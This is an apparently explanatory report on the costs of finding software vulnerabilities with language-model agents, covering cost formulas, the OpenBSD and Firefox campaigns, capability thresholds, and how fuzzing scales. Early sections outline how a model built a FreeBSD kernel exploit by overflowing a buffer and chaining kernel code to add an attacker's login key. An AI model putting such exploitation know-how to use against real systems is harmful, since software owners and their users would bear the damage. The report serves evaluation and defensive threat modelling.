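# Cost-adjusted threat models for AI-driven vulnerability discovery

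## Vulnerabilities, the tools that find them, and why cost matters

AI-driven vulnerability discovery is the use of language models to find security flaws in software, and sometimes to write code that exploits them. Automated programs for finding flaws have existed for decades. By 2026, general-purpose models could do much of the same work from a one-paragraph instruction, and their developers had begun to publish what the results cost. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The paper gives two accurate figures for the cost of the discovery, under $50 and under $20,000.

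### From bug to working exploit

A bug is a place where a program does something its developers did not intend. Most bugs are only a nuisance. A bug is a vulnerability if someone can use it to break a rule the software is supposed to enforce, such as who may read a file or run a command. A working exploit is code that uses one or more vulnerabilities to achieve a specified effect on a specified target.

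Carlini and colleagues describe another flaw in FreeBSD, a relative of OpenBSD that includes a server for sharing files over a network. When another computer tries to log in, the server copies part of the incoming message into a buffer, a fixed 128-byte stretch of memory. Other data already fills the first 32 bytes, which leaves room for 96. The server checked the length of what it was copying but allowed up to 400 bytes, so an attacker could write up to 304 bytes past the end of the buffer, over whatever the program kept there. This bug is a vulnerability because the message can come from a stranger on the internet.

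Turning such a bug into an exploit takes more work. The memory beyond the buffer usually holds the address of the code the processor will run next, so whoever overwrites it can control what the program does next. Operating systems defend against this by placing a check value behind the buffer, which reveals an overwrite, and by loading the system at an unpredictable address. Neither defence applied here, because the compiler had left out the check value based on how the programmers had declared the buffer, and FreeBSD does not randomise where its kernel (the core of the system) sits in memory. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that strung together fragments of code already in the kernel and added the attacker's key to the list of keys that allow administrator login.

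Many flaws are found but not turned into working exploits. A counting mistake in the video library FFmpeg dates from 2003 but became a vulnerability only in 2010, when a developer reorganised the code around it. Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily exploit it. In the Linux kernel, the same model found memory flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely. After several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them remotely, though it did write exploits that work for someone who already has an account on the machine.

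*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) distinguishes between products that are all called "bugs". A candidate report is output from a tool or model indicating that a vulnerability may exist. An accepted vulnerability is one that the software's maintainer or security team has confirmed. A price per "bug" means very little until one knows whether it is the price of a candidate report, an accepted vulnerability or a working exploit.

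A zero-day is a vulnerability the maintainer does not know about. An N-day has already been disclosed or patched, but remains on every machine without the fix. Carlini and colleagues argue that N-days are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because the flaw certainly exists and an attacker can use the patch to find it.

### Three ways to search

Fuzzing means running a program many times on inputs its developers did not expect and watching for faults. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) traces the name to 1990, when Miller and colleagues used "fuzz" for a program that fed random characters to other programs. A modern fuzzer repeatedly picks a sample input, alters it, runs the target on the result, records what happened and uses the record to choose the next input. A black-box fuzzer observes only the target's inputs and outputs. A grey-box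 fuzzer such as AFL also tracks which parts of the code each input reached, and keeps the inputs that reached somewhere new. Fuzzing uses almost no knowledge of how the program works and relies instead on trying inputs quickly. It works poorly when the program accepts only very specific inputs. The FreeBSD server, for instance, rejected any message without a 16-byte code matching an entry in its own table, and random bytes will practically never match one.

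Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of actual values, so that the length of a message is just *n*. At each branch, the tool uses a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, to determine which of the two directions are possible, and follows every one that is. The conditions collected along a path form its path condition, and *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020) explains that any input satisfying the path condition will send the real program down that path. In the FreeBSD case, the solver would look for an *n* larger than 96 that passes the check against 400, such as 97. The number of paths is a problem, because ten two-way branches in a row give up to 1,024 and thirty can give more than a billion. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016) points out that a loop whose condition depends on the input can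 produce infinitely many. The solver is also slow, so many tools reduce its work by running the program on real values alongside the symbols, which is known as concolic execution.

A language-model agent is a model that can use tools, such as a command line or a debugger, and that sees the result of each action before it takes the next. In this report, a run is one attempt by an agent at one task, and it ends when the agent succeeds, gives up or reaches a budget limit. Carlini and colleagues put the target program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a security vulnerability. In a typical run, the model reads code, guesses what might be wrong, runs the program to test the guess, and repeats. It then reports either that there is no bug or that it found one, with steps to reproduce it. To stop hundreds of copies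 from finding the same flaw, the researchers pointed each at a different file, starting with the files that the model had ranked most likely to contain something interesting.

All three tools need an oracle, which is a check that tells whether an input triggered a flaw. The early fuzzers checked only whether the program crashed, but many memory errors don't cause a crash. AddressSanitizer, a memory-error detector that developers build into a test copy of the program, catches those as well. A fuzzer needs an oracle because nobody could inspect millions of executions by hand. Symbolic execution needs one because the solver can't look for a forbidden condition until somebody writes it down. An agent needs one to separate real findings from plausible inventions, and this works very well for memory errors. When Anthropic's researchers sent Mozilla 112 bugs that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6,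 had found in Firefox, all of them were real.

Logic flaws have no such oracle. If a login page lets somebody in without a password, a memory checker won't flag it, because the program has made no memory error, even though its designers didn't intend that behaviour. An agent can often spot the mismatch, but a person then has to read the candidate report and decide whether the flaw is real, and that person's hours are part of the cost.

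### Tokens, prices and inference compute

Language models process text in tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that one token is roughly four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word. Developers sell access to their models through an API, an interface that lets other programs send requests, and charge by the token. They charge more for output tokens, which the model generates, than for input tokens, which the customer sends. Output tokens include reasoning that the customer never sees. The model's share of a run's cost is the number of input tokens times the input price, plus the number of output tokens times the output price. Pesoli and colleagues add a separate term for the machines on which the agent builds and tests the software.

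Token prices vary widely between models. OpenAI's list for November 2026 has GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and GPT-6 Luna at a hundredth of those prices. Prices also fall over time. Mythos Preview cost $25 and $125 when it appeared in April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. Its successor that November is a stronger model and costs about a third as much, at $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Token prices alone don't determine what a finding costs, since a cheap model may use far more tokens on the same task or never finish it.

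Caching can greatly reduce the cost of a run. An agent typically sends its whole history back to the model at every step, so most of its input is text the model has already processed, and developers charge much less for that text. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, for example, costs $8 per million tokens of fresh input but $0.20 per million tokens of cached input. A hypothetical run on that model with 10 million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens would cost $84 without caching. If 95% of the input came from the cache, it would cost about $10, excluding any fee for storing the text. Readers therefore can't work out a run's price from its token count alone, or how much work the model did from the price alone.

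Inference compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task, rather than during training. People usually count it in tokens, and evaluators can use it on one long run or many short ones. Tasks that would take a skilled person longer seem to need more of it. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that on cybersecurity and software-engineering tasks, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's. Tasks vary widely around that trend, and AISI calls human time an imperfect proxy for difficulty. At Fable 5.2's prices, a billion input tokens cost $8,000 uncached, or $200 if all of them come from the cache.

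### Evaluations, thresholds and threat models

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do under stated conditions. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds. In capture-the-flag tasks, the model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden string. The harder test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates these steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. With a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is good evidence of what the model can do against weakly protected networks, but much weaker evidence for well-defended ones.

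A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a developer or regulator has said that extra safeguards will apply, such as restricting who gets the model. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms: Fable 5.2 is open to everybody but diverts many security questions to weaker models, while Mythos 5.2 goes only to organisations the company has vetted. Whether a model reaches a threshold can depend on how many tokens the testers let it use. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the security company Irregular, reports that about 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. It gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a threshold it had seemed well short of. Runs at the 50-million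 limit cost a fairly modest average of around $10 each, though an evaluator has to pay that for many tasks and several repeats of each.

Setting a threshold requires an account of the harm it is meant to prevent, which a threat model provides. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes threat modelling as systematically working out the routes by which various actors might use AI to cause harm. Developers then build evaluations around those routes. Here, a threat model specifies who attacks, what they want and how much they can spend, although many published evaluations leave out spending.

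### For how much, and for whom

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that saying a model can do a task often doesn't mean much without saying what it costs. Suppose a model solves a task in 1% of runs and each run costs $1. Somebody who keeps trying will spend $100, on average, for a success. Irregular calls this figure the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeeded. Many criminals can afford $100, so the low success rate is misleadingly reassuring. Testers should also report what they spent on tasks the model failed to solve. An unsolved task is decent evidence of a limit if they spent $10,000 on it, but hardly any if they gave up after $2.

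The arithmetic holds for one task repeated many times, but not for an average across a set of tasks. There, a 1% success rate might mean that every task is solved once in a hundred tries, or that one task in a hundred is solved every time and the rest never are. In the second case, paying for more attempts would not solve any more tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) takes a related approach and compares models at fixed levels of spending, on defensive investigations as well as attacks, because defenders also have limited budgets.

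In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) suggest looking at a model's results with both large and small compute budgets. Results with a large budget indicate what a well-funded attacker could do, while those with a small budget indicate how widely the same ability might spread. Cost matters more to some attackers than to others. Irregular treats it as the main barrier for a criminal group that tries thousands of systems and needs to break into only a few, and thinks such a group could afford even $1,000 per operation. A state agency attacking one well-defended network may care far more about succeeding in its first few attempts, before anyone notices, than about cost.

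Access to a model can depend on more than price. Mythos 5.2, for example, is officially available only to vetted customers, whatever their budget. Costs also vary between users. A group that cannot reproduce a laboratory's test set-up will pay more per success than the laboratory did, while a skilled team with better tools may pay less.

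## Adding up the cost of one finding

The cost of a finding is the total amount spent divided by the number of findings. Published figures differ largely because people count different things as findings, so a cost estimate has to start by defining what counts as one.

### Choosing the unit

Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) tracks the flaws that the company's models have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, the models had produced 37,966 candidate reports. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009 as real. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, more than half of them without outside review, and had fixed 629 of the flaws.

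Suppose, for illustration, that the whole programme had cost $1 million. That would be $26 per candidate report, $166 per confirmed finding and about $1,590 per fix. The firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates, so further review would lower the cost per confirmed finding. The cost per fix will fall as maintainers fix more of the confirmed findings.

Maintainers may also later reject a finding that the dashboard counts as confirmed, since outside firms decide whether it is real. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the confirmed total includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainer does not intend to fix.

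Many buyers of security work care only about serious flaws, so they want a price per high-severity vulnerability, but that price depends on who rates the severity. In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues reported that their contractors agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. A month later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave results for 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical, so a price based on the model's own ratings would be too low by a factor of about 1.6. Maintainers can be stricter still. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* covers 27 findings with public identifiers. The model had rated eight of them critical, and only one of those ratings held.

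A bug can be correctly rated high severity even if nobody has a working exploit for it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that a single serious bug usually isn't enough to compromise Firefox, because the browser runs each website's code in a sandbox, a process with very limited access to the rest of the machine. A real attacker generally has to chain several exploits together. Mozilla also rates bugs without building exploits to test them. It rates a bug as high severity based on the kind of memory error it causes, and assumes that somebody could exploit it with enough effort. The price per high-severity Firefox bug therefore covers only one component of an attack.

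The right unit for counting findings depends on who is using the estimate. A maintainer should probably care most about accepted fixes, and someone modelling an attacker about working exploits. Candidate reports are fine for comparing two tools on the same code, as long as someone checks how many are real.

### The cost model

Pesoli and colleagues split the bill for a campaign into five parts:

```
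C_total = C_G + C_V + C_I + C_R + C_T
```

C_G is the cost of generating candidate reports. C_V is the cost of validation, which means reproducing each candidate and removing duplicates. C_I is the cost of impact assessment, or working out whether an attacker could really use the flaw. C_R is the cost of remediation, which includes preparing a patch, tests and an explanation. C_T is the cost of triage, which here covers everything the recipient does to prioritise, review and ship the fix.

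The generation cost comes mostly from tokens:

```
C_G = q × (T_in × r_in + T_out × r_out) + C_tools
```

Here q is the number of runs, T_in and T_out are the average numbers of input and output tokens per run, and r_in and r_out are the prices per token. C_tools is the cost of everything other than tokens, such as the machines that build and run the target program.

Anthropic's *Pricing* gives an example that fits the formula. A one-hour session on Claude Opus 5 uses 50,000 input tokens at $5 per million and 15,000 output tokens at $25 per million. The input costs $0.25, the output $0.375 and the hour of machine time $0.08, for a total of $0.705. A thousand such sessions would cost $705, though real security runs are usually far longer. If some input comes from the cache, r_in has to be the average price across fresh and cached tokens.

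The other four parts are people's time:

```
C_V = N_c × h_v × w_v
C_I = N_s × h_i × w_i
C_R = N_s × h_r × w_r
C_T = N_s × h_t × w_t
```

N_c is the number of candidate reports, and π_s is the share that turn out to be genuine vulnerabilities, so the number of genuine vulnerabilities is N_s = N_c × π_s. The subscripts v, i, r and t stand for the validation, impact assessment, remediation and triage stages. For each stage, h is the hours one item takes and w is the full hourly cost of the person doing the work.

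Validation is the odd one out, because it multiplies by N_c. Somebody has to check every candidate, including the bad ones, while the later stages apply only to the vulnerabilities that survive. Dividing by the right count then gives the unit prices:

```
cost per validated finding    = (C_G + C_V) / (N_c × π_s)
cost per exploitable finding  = (C_G + C_V + C_I) / (N_c × π_s × π_e)
cost per accepted fix         = (C_G + C_V + C_R + C_T) / (N_c × π_s)
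```

The new symbol, π_e, is the share of genuine vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit under the threat model in use.

It's worth substituting the validation formula into the cost per validated finding, which gives:

```
cost per validated finding = C_G / N_s + (h_v × w_v) / π_s
```

The second term, the cost of validation, doesn't depend on the price of tokens. If checking a candidate takes an hour, the checker costs $150 an hour and one candidate in five is genuine, validation adds $750 to every finding even if the model is free. If four in five are genuine, it adds about $188. Past a certain point, a higher share of genuine candidates saves more money than cheaper tokens. An automatic oracle also lowers the cost of validation, by reducing the hours spent on each candidate.

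The formula for the cost of an accepted fix seems too optimistic because it divides by all genuine vulnerabilities, as if maintainers fixed every one. According to Anthropic's dashboard, they had fixed about an eighth of what they had received. Dividing by the number of shipped fixes would be safer, although it overstates the eventual cost per fix while patches are still pending.

The model also describes a defender's costs. An attacker has no reason to pay for remediation or the maintainer's triage, and doesn't need to validate every candidate if the first good one is enough. But an attacker needs a working exploit, which usually takes much more work than the argument for impact that a maintainer needs. An evaluator who uses the defender's total in a threat model will get a cost that is too high or too low.

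### OpenBSD: $50, $20,000 or a few hundred dollars

The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash machines remotely. Carlini and colleagues found it in a campaign of about 1,000 runs that cost under $20,000, or less than $20 per run on average. The campaign also produced "several dozen" other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but the researchers warn that this number makes sense only with hindsight.

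The $50 figure understates the cost of finding the flaw because nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed. Each agent started from a different file, and most of them were never going to find this flaw. On average, $50 pays for two or three runs. If only one run in the thousand leads to the flaw, the chance of that run being among them is about 0.25%. To be reasonably sure of finding the flaw, someone would have to pay for most of the thousand runs.

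The $50 figure is roughly right for someone who already knows which file to look at, perhaps because a patch has just appeared. They can skip the other runs, though they may still need a few attempts. Pesoli and colleagues likewise distinguish between replaying a known finding and discovering a new one. Much of the cost of discovery goes on reaching the right part of the code, which is where a replay starts.

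Calling it a "$20,000 bug" is also wrong, because the same money bought the other findings. Pesoli and colleagues take "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48 and divide:

```
$20,000 / 48 = $417
$20,000 / 24 = $833
```

Since the campaign cost less than $20,000, these are upper limits on the average cost for those two counts. They cover only the search. Carlini and colleagues also had a second agent filter the reports and people triage the bugs, but they didn't publish the hours spent. If half of the findings were duplicates or harmless, the limits would double to $833 and $1,667, excluding the cost of checking.

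The average finding from a campaign like this one costs several hundred dollars plus validation. For somebody who wants a flaw at least as serious as the crash flaw, the most critical one the campaign found, $20,000 is the better estimate. That estimate is weak because it comes from one campaign, and another thousand runs might find a more serious flaw or nothing comparable.

### Firefox: 112 reports and 22 vulnerabilities

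The Firefox campaign provides much less information about the cost of searching, but far more about what happens to the reports. In early 2026 Anthropic spent two weeks searching Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6, covering nearly 6,000 C++ files. It sent Mozilla 112 unique reports. Mozilla classified 22 of the bugs as vulnerabilities, 14 of them high severity.

Anthropic gave no cost for this search. Pesoli and colleagues therefore assume a bill of $5,000 to $20,000 for the model and its tools. For validation, they assume that each report takes between half an hour and two hours of an expert's time, at $100 to $250 an hour:

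```
lowest:  112 × 0.5 hours × $100 = $5,600
highest: 112 × 2 hours × $250   = $56,000
```

The table spreads both bills over each possible unit. Every dollar figure in it rests on those assumptions, and only the counts are real.

| | Total | Per report (112) | Per vulnerability (22) | Per high-severity vulnerability (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | $5,000–$20,000 | $45–$179 | $227–$909 | $357–$1,429 |
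| Validation | $5,600–$56,000 | $50–$500 | $255–$2,545 | $400–$4,000 |
| Both | $10,600–$76,000 | $95–$679 | $482–$3,455 | $757–$5,429 |

Checking the reports could easily cost as much as producing them, and possibly several times more. Help Net Security puts the cost of finding a vulnerability worth acting on at a few thousand dollars, which would be near the top of this range, but it doesn't show how it calculated that figure.

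Two figures allow a rough check on the generation cost. Anthropic says that finding these vulnerabilities was about ten times cheaper than exploiting them, and a separate experiment produced two crude exploits for about $4,000, or $2,000 each. That suggests finding cost around $200 per vulnerability, or $4,400 for all 22, slightly below the assumed range. The true validation cost may also be towards the low end, because Anthropic's reports came with minimal test cases, detailed demonstrations and candidate patches, which Mozilla's engineers singled out as the reasons they could trust the reports.

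Mozilla classed 22 of the 112 bugs, or 19.6%, as vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 were real bugs, so 19.6% is not the model's accuracy. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) describes the remaining 90 or so as non-security bugs.

That share also depended on what Anthropic chose to send. Three of its researchers checked the first bug before reporting it, and by the time they finished, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk, including crashes that might have no security implications. If Anthropic had held back the doubtful crashes, the share would have been higher even though the model had found the same number of vulnerabilities.

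19.6% is still the right value of π_s for the cost model. Mozilla's engineers had to review about five reports for every vulnerability, and their time costs the same whether the other four are ordinary bugs or false alarms. But ordinary bugs are often worth fixing anyway, so assigning the whole cost to the 22 vulnerabilities probably overstates the cost of finding each one a little.

Bulk submission also moved much of the validation from Anthropic to Mozilla. This would make Anthropic's own bill for the campaign look smaller, but the formula counts the validation hours whichever organisation pays for them.

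### What the published totals leave out

Most published totals cover the tokens for one successful campaign, so several other costs are easy to miss. The OpenBSD campaign, at its less favourable figure of $833 per finding, shows roughly how much each one matters.

Carlini and colleagues included the unsuccessful runs within their campaign, but a whole campaign that finds nothing is much less likely to be made public. Pesoli and colleagues point out that most published results come from well-resourced organisations with strong incentives to report success. If a team searches three projects for $20,000 each and gets all 24 of its findings from one, the cost per finding is $2,500, three times the figure for the successful campaign alone. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the real ratio of failed to successful campaigns.

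**Building the harness.** A harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its commands and controls what information it receives at each step. Anthropic's harness for OpenBSD was simple, so it may have cost little to build. Mozilla needed much more. It built its harness on its existing fuzzing infrastructure, ran it on many virtual machines in parallel, and connected it to the systems that remove duplicates, track bugs and ship fixes. Getting this to work took many rounds of adjustment with the engineers who were receiving the bugs. More than 100 people contributed code to the wider effort.

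Building the harness is a fixed cost, so the cost per finding falls as the number of findings grows. If a harness took $100,000 of engineering time (an invented figure), it would add about $4,200 to each of 24 findings. It would add only about $370 to each of the 271 bugs that Mozilla found with Mythos Preview and fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla also says that changing models is trivial once the pipeline exists, which makes the next campaign cheaper. A newcomer who hasn't built a pipeline can't assume the same marginal cost.

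The quality of the harness also changes the token bill. Lu and Chen (2026), in *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, gave four agents the same ten tasks from CyberGym, a benchmark of known flaws in open-source C and C++ programs. Three of the agents used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Of these, OpenCode crashed all ten programs for a total of $8.58, while Cybench crashed five for $49.34. Including failed runs, OpenCode cost $0.86 per success and Cybench $9.87, more than eleven times as much. Each agent tried each task only once, so the exact ratio isn't reliable. The agents were also told where input enters the program, so these figures are poor estimates of the price of a zero-day. They are good evidence, though, that the cost of using a model depends on the harness.

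Harnesses can also call a second, cheaper model, and the cost of a finding should include its tokens. Lu and Chen tested Revelio, an add-on that suggests likely flaws before the main agent starts. With the agent Codex, Revelio cut the main model's cost by about 39%, but calls to the second model raised the total cost to about 15% above the original. The add-on may still have been worth the extra cost, since Codex solved all ten tasks with it and eight without it.

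**Expert choice of target.** Someone has to decide where to search. Anthropic began with Firefox's JavaScript engine because it handles untrusted code from websites and can be analysed separately from the rest of the browser. Mozilla chooses files and functions using both human judgement and automated signals. Choosing targets well can greatly reduce the token bill, which makes the model look cheaper to use than it is. Suppose an expert spends eight hours at $200 an hour narrowing a search from 1,000 files to the 100 that matter. At $20 per file, the token bill falls from $20,000 to $2,000. The search costs $3,600 once the expert's time is included, and a team without the expert would still have to pay $20,000.

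Some of this work is cheap to automate, as the model's own ranking of the OpenBSD files shows. But somebody still chose OpenBSD, and an evaluator should ask how many other projects they considered or tried first.

**Duplicates.** Agents working in parallel often find the same flaw, even when they start from different files. When Anthropic updated its dashboard in November 2026, several totals were lower than in October, mostly because many reported findings had turned out to duplicate its other findings. If a quarter of the 24 OpenBSD findings were duplicates, 18 would remain and the cost per finding would rise from $833 to $1,111. Duplicates also take up validation time because a reviewer may have to understand two reports fairly well before realising that they describe the same flaw. A model may also find flaws that someone else has already reported, which is a success for the model in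 one sense but gives the maintainer nothing new.

Carlini and colleagues say that one of their Linux exploits cost under $1,000 at API pricing, but they don't say which prices they used for the $20,000 OpenBSD total. This matters because the same tokens can have several prices. Anthropic halves its list price for batch work that customers can wait for, and large customers can negotiate further discounts. List prices also differ between models. If the OpenBSD total was calculated at Mythos Preview's list price without caching, the same tokens would cost about $6,400 at Anthropic's price for Claude Fable 5.2.

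Tokens billed at a list price of $20,000 might cost the company that runs the model about $11,600 to serve. This rough estimate divides the bill by 1.72, which was the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to its spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to the research firm Sacra. The true cost may well be lower, because that spending includes computing that isn't used to serve customers.

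Most threat models should use the price customers pay for a model rather than the provider's own cost, because an outside attacker who rents a model pays about as much as any other customer. The provider's cost matters when estimating how much searching a laboratory could afford to do itself. For an attacker who runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the relevant costs are the hardware and the people to operate it.

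## What fuzzing costs

A fuzzer uses no tokens, so the cost of generating its findings is almost entirely machine time. Machine time is cheap, and a fuzzer often finds bugs quickly in a program that nobody has fuzzed before. But each new bug tends to cost more than the one before it. After a while, the average cost per bug is a poor guide to the cost of the next one.

### Known bugs are cheap, new ones are not

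Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how the number of bugs found grows with the number of machines. They ran two widely used grey-box fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on nearly 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. LibFuzzer ran in six-hour campaigns, four on each of 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, and 20 on each of 25 programs containing a known vulnerability. AFL ran ten campaigns on each of six programs. Most lasted 96 hours. Those on the XML library libxml2 lasted 90 days and account for about 2.5 of the four years, so the evidence about long campaigns comes mostly from one program.

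Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by recording when one machine made each discovery and dividing those times by the number of machines, so a bug that took 64 minutes on one machine counts as taking one minute on 64. This assumes that the machines lose no time coordinating and instantly share every useful input. Real clusters fall short of this, so finding extra bugs takes more machines than these results suggest. In a small test with fuzzers that actually ran in parallel, 32 grey-box fuzzers that didn't share inputs scaled little better than 32 black-box ones.

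The paper states its results as empirical laws. Finding the same known bugs in half the time takes twice as many machines. The number of machines needed to find more new bugs in the same amount of time grows exponentially with the number of additional bugs. If one more bug takes twice as many machines, two more take four times as many, and ten more take about a thousand times as many.

On the 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, increasing the number of machines from 1 to 32 exposed about four more vulnerabilities in eight minutes, or a little under one per doubling. A linear fit to the logarithm of the number of machines explained 97% of the variation. The number of useful inputs AFL collected followed the same pattern on three of the six programs it fuzzed and grew even more slowly on the others. On Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes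 than eight did.

The evidence for the law about known bugs is weaker than it looks. Using 512 machines appears to cut the time needed to expose the same vulnerabilities from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute, but that result is guaranteed because every time was divided by 512. The law is still plausible for real fuzzers that share inputs well. The result for new bugs is empirical, because it depends on how the discoveries were spread over time. It also fits an older study by Zhao and Liu, described in *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023), in which black-box fuzzers found fewer bugs as time went on in all six projects examined.

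Böhme and Falk illustrate the law with a hypothetical case. Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, so it uses 100 times as many for a month, finds five new critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker then runs the same fuzzer for a month on 5 million machines, twice as many as Google used that month. Böhme and Falk put the attacker's chance of finding an unknown critical bug at about 15% or less. With 250 million machines, the attacker would find five such bugs or fewer.

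The 15% figure looks too low. It matches log 2 / log 100, the size of a doubling relative to a hundredfold increase on a logarithmic scale. But if a hundredfold increase finds five bugs, a doubling should find 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 bugs on average, which gives a roughly even chance of finding at least one. The 15% would be about right if the hundredfold increase had found only one bug. Even so, the attacker needs 5 million machines for a month to get that roughly even chance.

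### Why the cost grows exponentially

A simple model of black-box fuzzing explains the pattern. Suppose each random input has a probability p_i of triggering bug i. The chance that n inputs all miss the bug is (1 − p_i)^n, so the expected number of bugs found after n inputs is:

```
S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]
```

If one input in a million triggers a bug, a fuzzer has about a 0.1% chance of finding it after 1,000 inputs and about a 1% chance after 10,000. At this stage, ten times the inputs give about ten times the chance. The chance reaches 63% after a million inputs, and after ten million the fuzzer has almost certainly found the bug, so further inputs add almost nothing.

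Each bug therefore goes from almost certainly missed to almost certainly found when n is somewhere around 1/p_i. This means that S(n) is roughly the number of bugs with p_i above 1/n. Ten times as many inputs lower that cut-off by a factor of ten, which brings in only the bugs between the old cut-off and the new one. If there are about k bugs in every tenfold range of p_i, then:

```
S(n) ≈ k × log10(n) + constant
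```

Suppose a program has ten bugs, which one input in a thousand triggers, one in ten thousand, and so on down to one in a trillion. The formula for S(n) gives these results:

| Inputs so far | Expected bugs found | Average inputs per bug | Inputs for the latest bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.7 | 270,000 | 900,000 |
| 10 million | 4.7 | 2.1 million | 9 million |
| 100 million | 5.7 | 17 million | 90 million |
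| 1 billion | 6.7 | 148 million | 900 million |

The latest bug always costs more than the average bug, rising from about three times the average to about six. In a program where each doubling of inputs finds one more bug, the next bug costs as much as the whole campaign so far.

The law for known bugs follows from the same model. A fuzzer that generates twice as many inputs per minute reaches any given number of inputs in half the time, so it finds the same bugs in half the time.

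The logarithmic relationship depends on the p_i being spread over many orders of magnitude. If every bug were equally hard to hit, the fuzzer would find most of them at around the same point and almost none after that. Böhme and Falk checked this with simulations in which the rarest bugs could be about four billion times harder to find than the most common. The number of bugs found rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of machines when there were 1,000 bugs, but not when there was only one. They present the simulations as an explanation of their data, not as a proof.

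The model is also too simple for grey-box fuzzers. These build on their earlier inputs, so the p_i change during a campaign. Still, the measured curves for LibFuzzer look much like the model's.

### What makes new bugs cheap again

The law for new bugs assumes that the program, the fuzzer and its starting inputs stay the same. If any of these changes, some of the p_i may rise sharply, and bugs that fuzzing could not practically find before become cheap to find.

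Better seeds, the sample inputs a fuzzer starts from, can greatly reduce the number of tries needed to find a crash. In a talk at the event Never Work in Theory, Böhme described a program that crashes only on the four characters "bad!". A fuzzer that picks four random characters needs about 4 billion tries on average. One that starts from "bad?" and changes a single character at a time needs about 1,000.

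A fuzzer also needs a fuzz target, a small piece of code that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the part of the program under test. If no target reaches a vulnerable function, p_i is zero and adding machines will not find the flaw. Google used targets written by a language model to find such a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, and said the existing human-written targets could not have exposed it. The flaw had probably been there for two decades (The Hacker News, 2024). Repairing broken targets can also expose old flaws, and FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* lists another OpenSSL flaw, 25 years old, that surfaced after such a repair.

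Changed code keeps adding new bugs. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) covers about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 OSS-Fuzz projects. The first session found a bug in 36% of projects and the second in 20%. The share fell below 5% by the 26th session and then settled at a median of about 2.2%. About one session in three found a bug at the start, compared with about one in 46 later on.

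The marginal cost therefore rose about sixteenfold and then roughly levelled off, which the law for a fixed program doesn't predict. If the yield grew with the logarithm of the number of sessions, the thousandth session would find about a thousandth as much as the first. New code is the most likely reason for the difference. Shirai and colleagues cite an earlier finding that recent changes had introduced 77% of the bugs that fuzzing found. *ClusterFuzz* (Arya and Chang, 2019) gives a lower share for OSS-Fuzz, about 40%, but that is still a large supply of new bugs that are probably easy to find.

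Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, examined 23,907 bugs in 316 projects and found that many projects had long quiet periods broken by bursts of discoveries. A cost estimate based on a few months of one project could easily be far too high or too low.

A different fuzzer can also find bugs that the old one missed. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* describes how, after a sophisticated fuzzer has run for many millions of iterations, someone may find many more good bugs with five lines of Python. It argues that running two fuzzers for one month is better than running one for two months.

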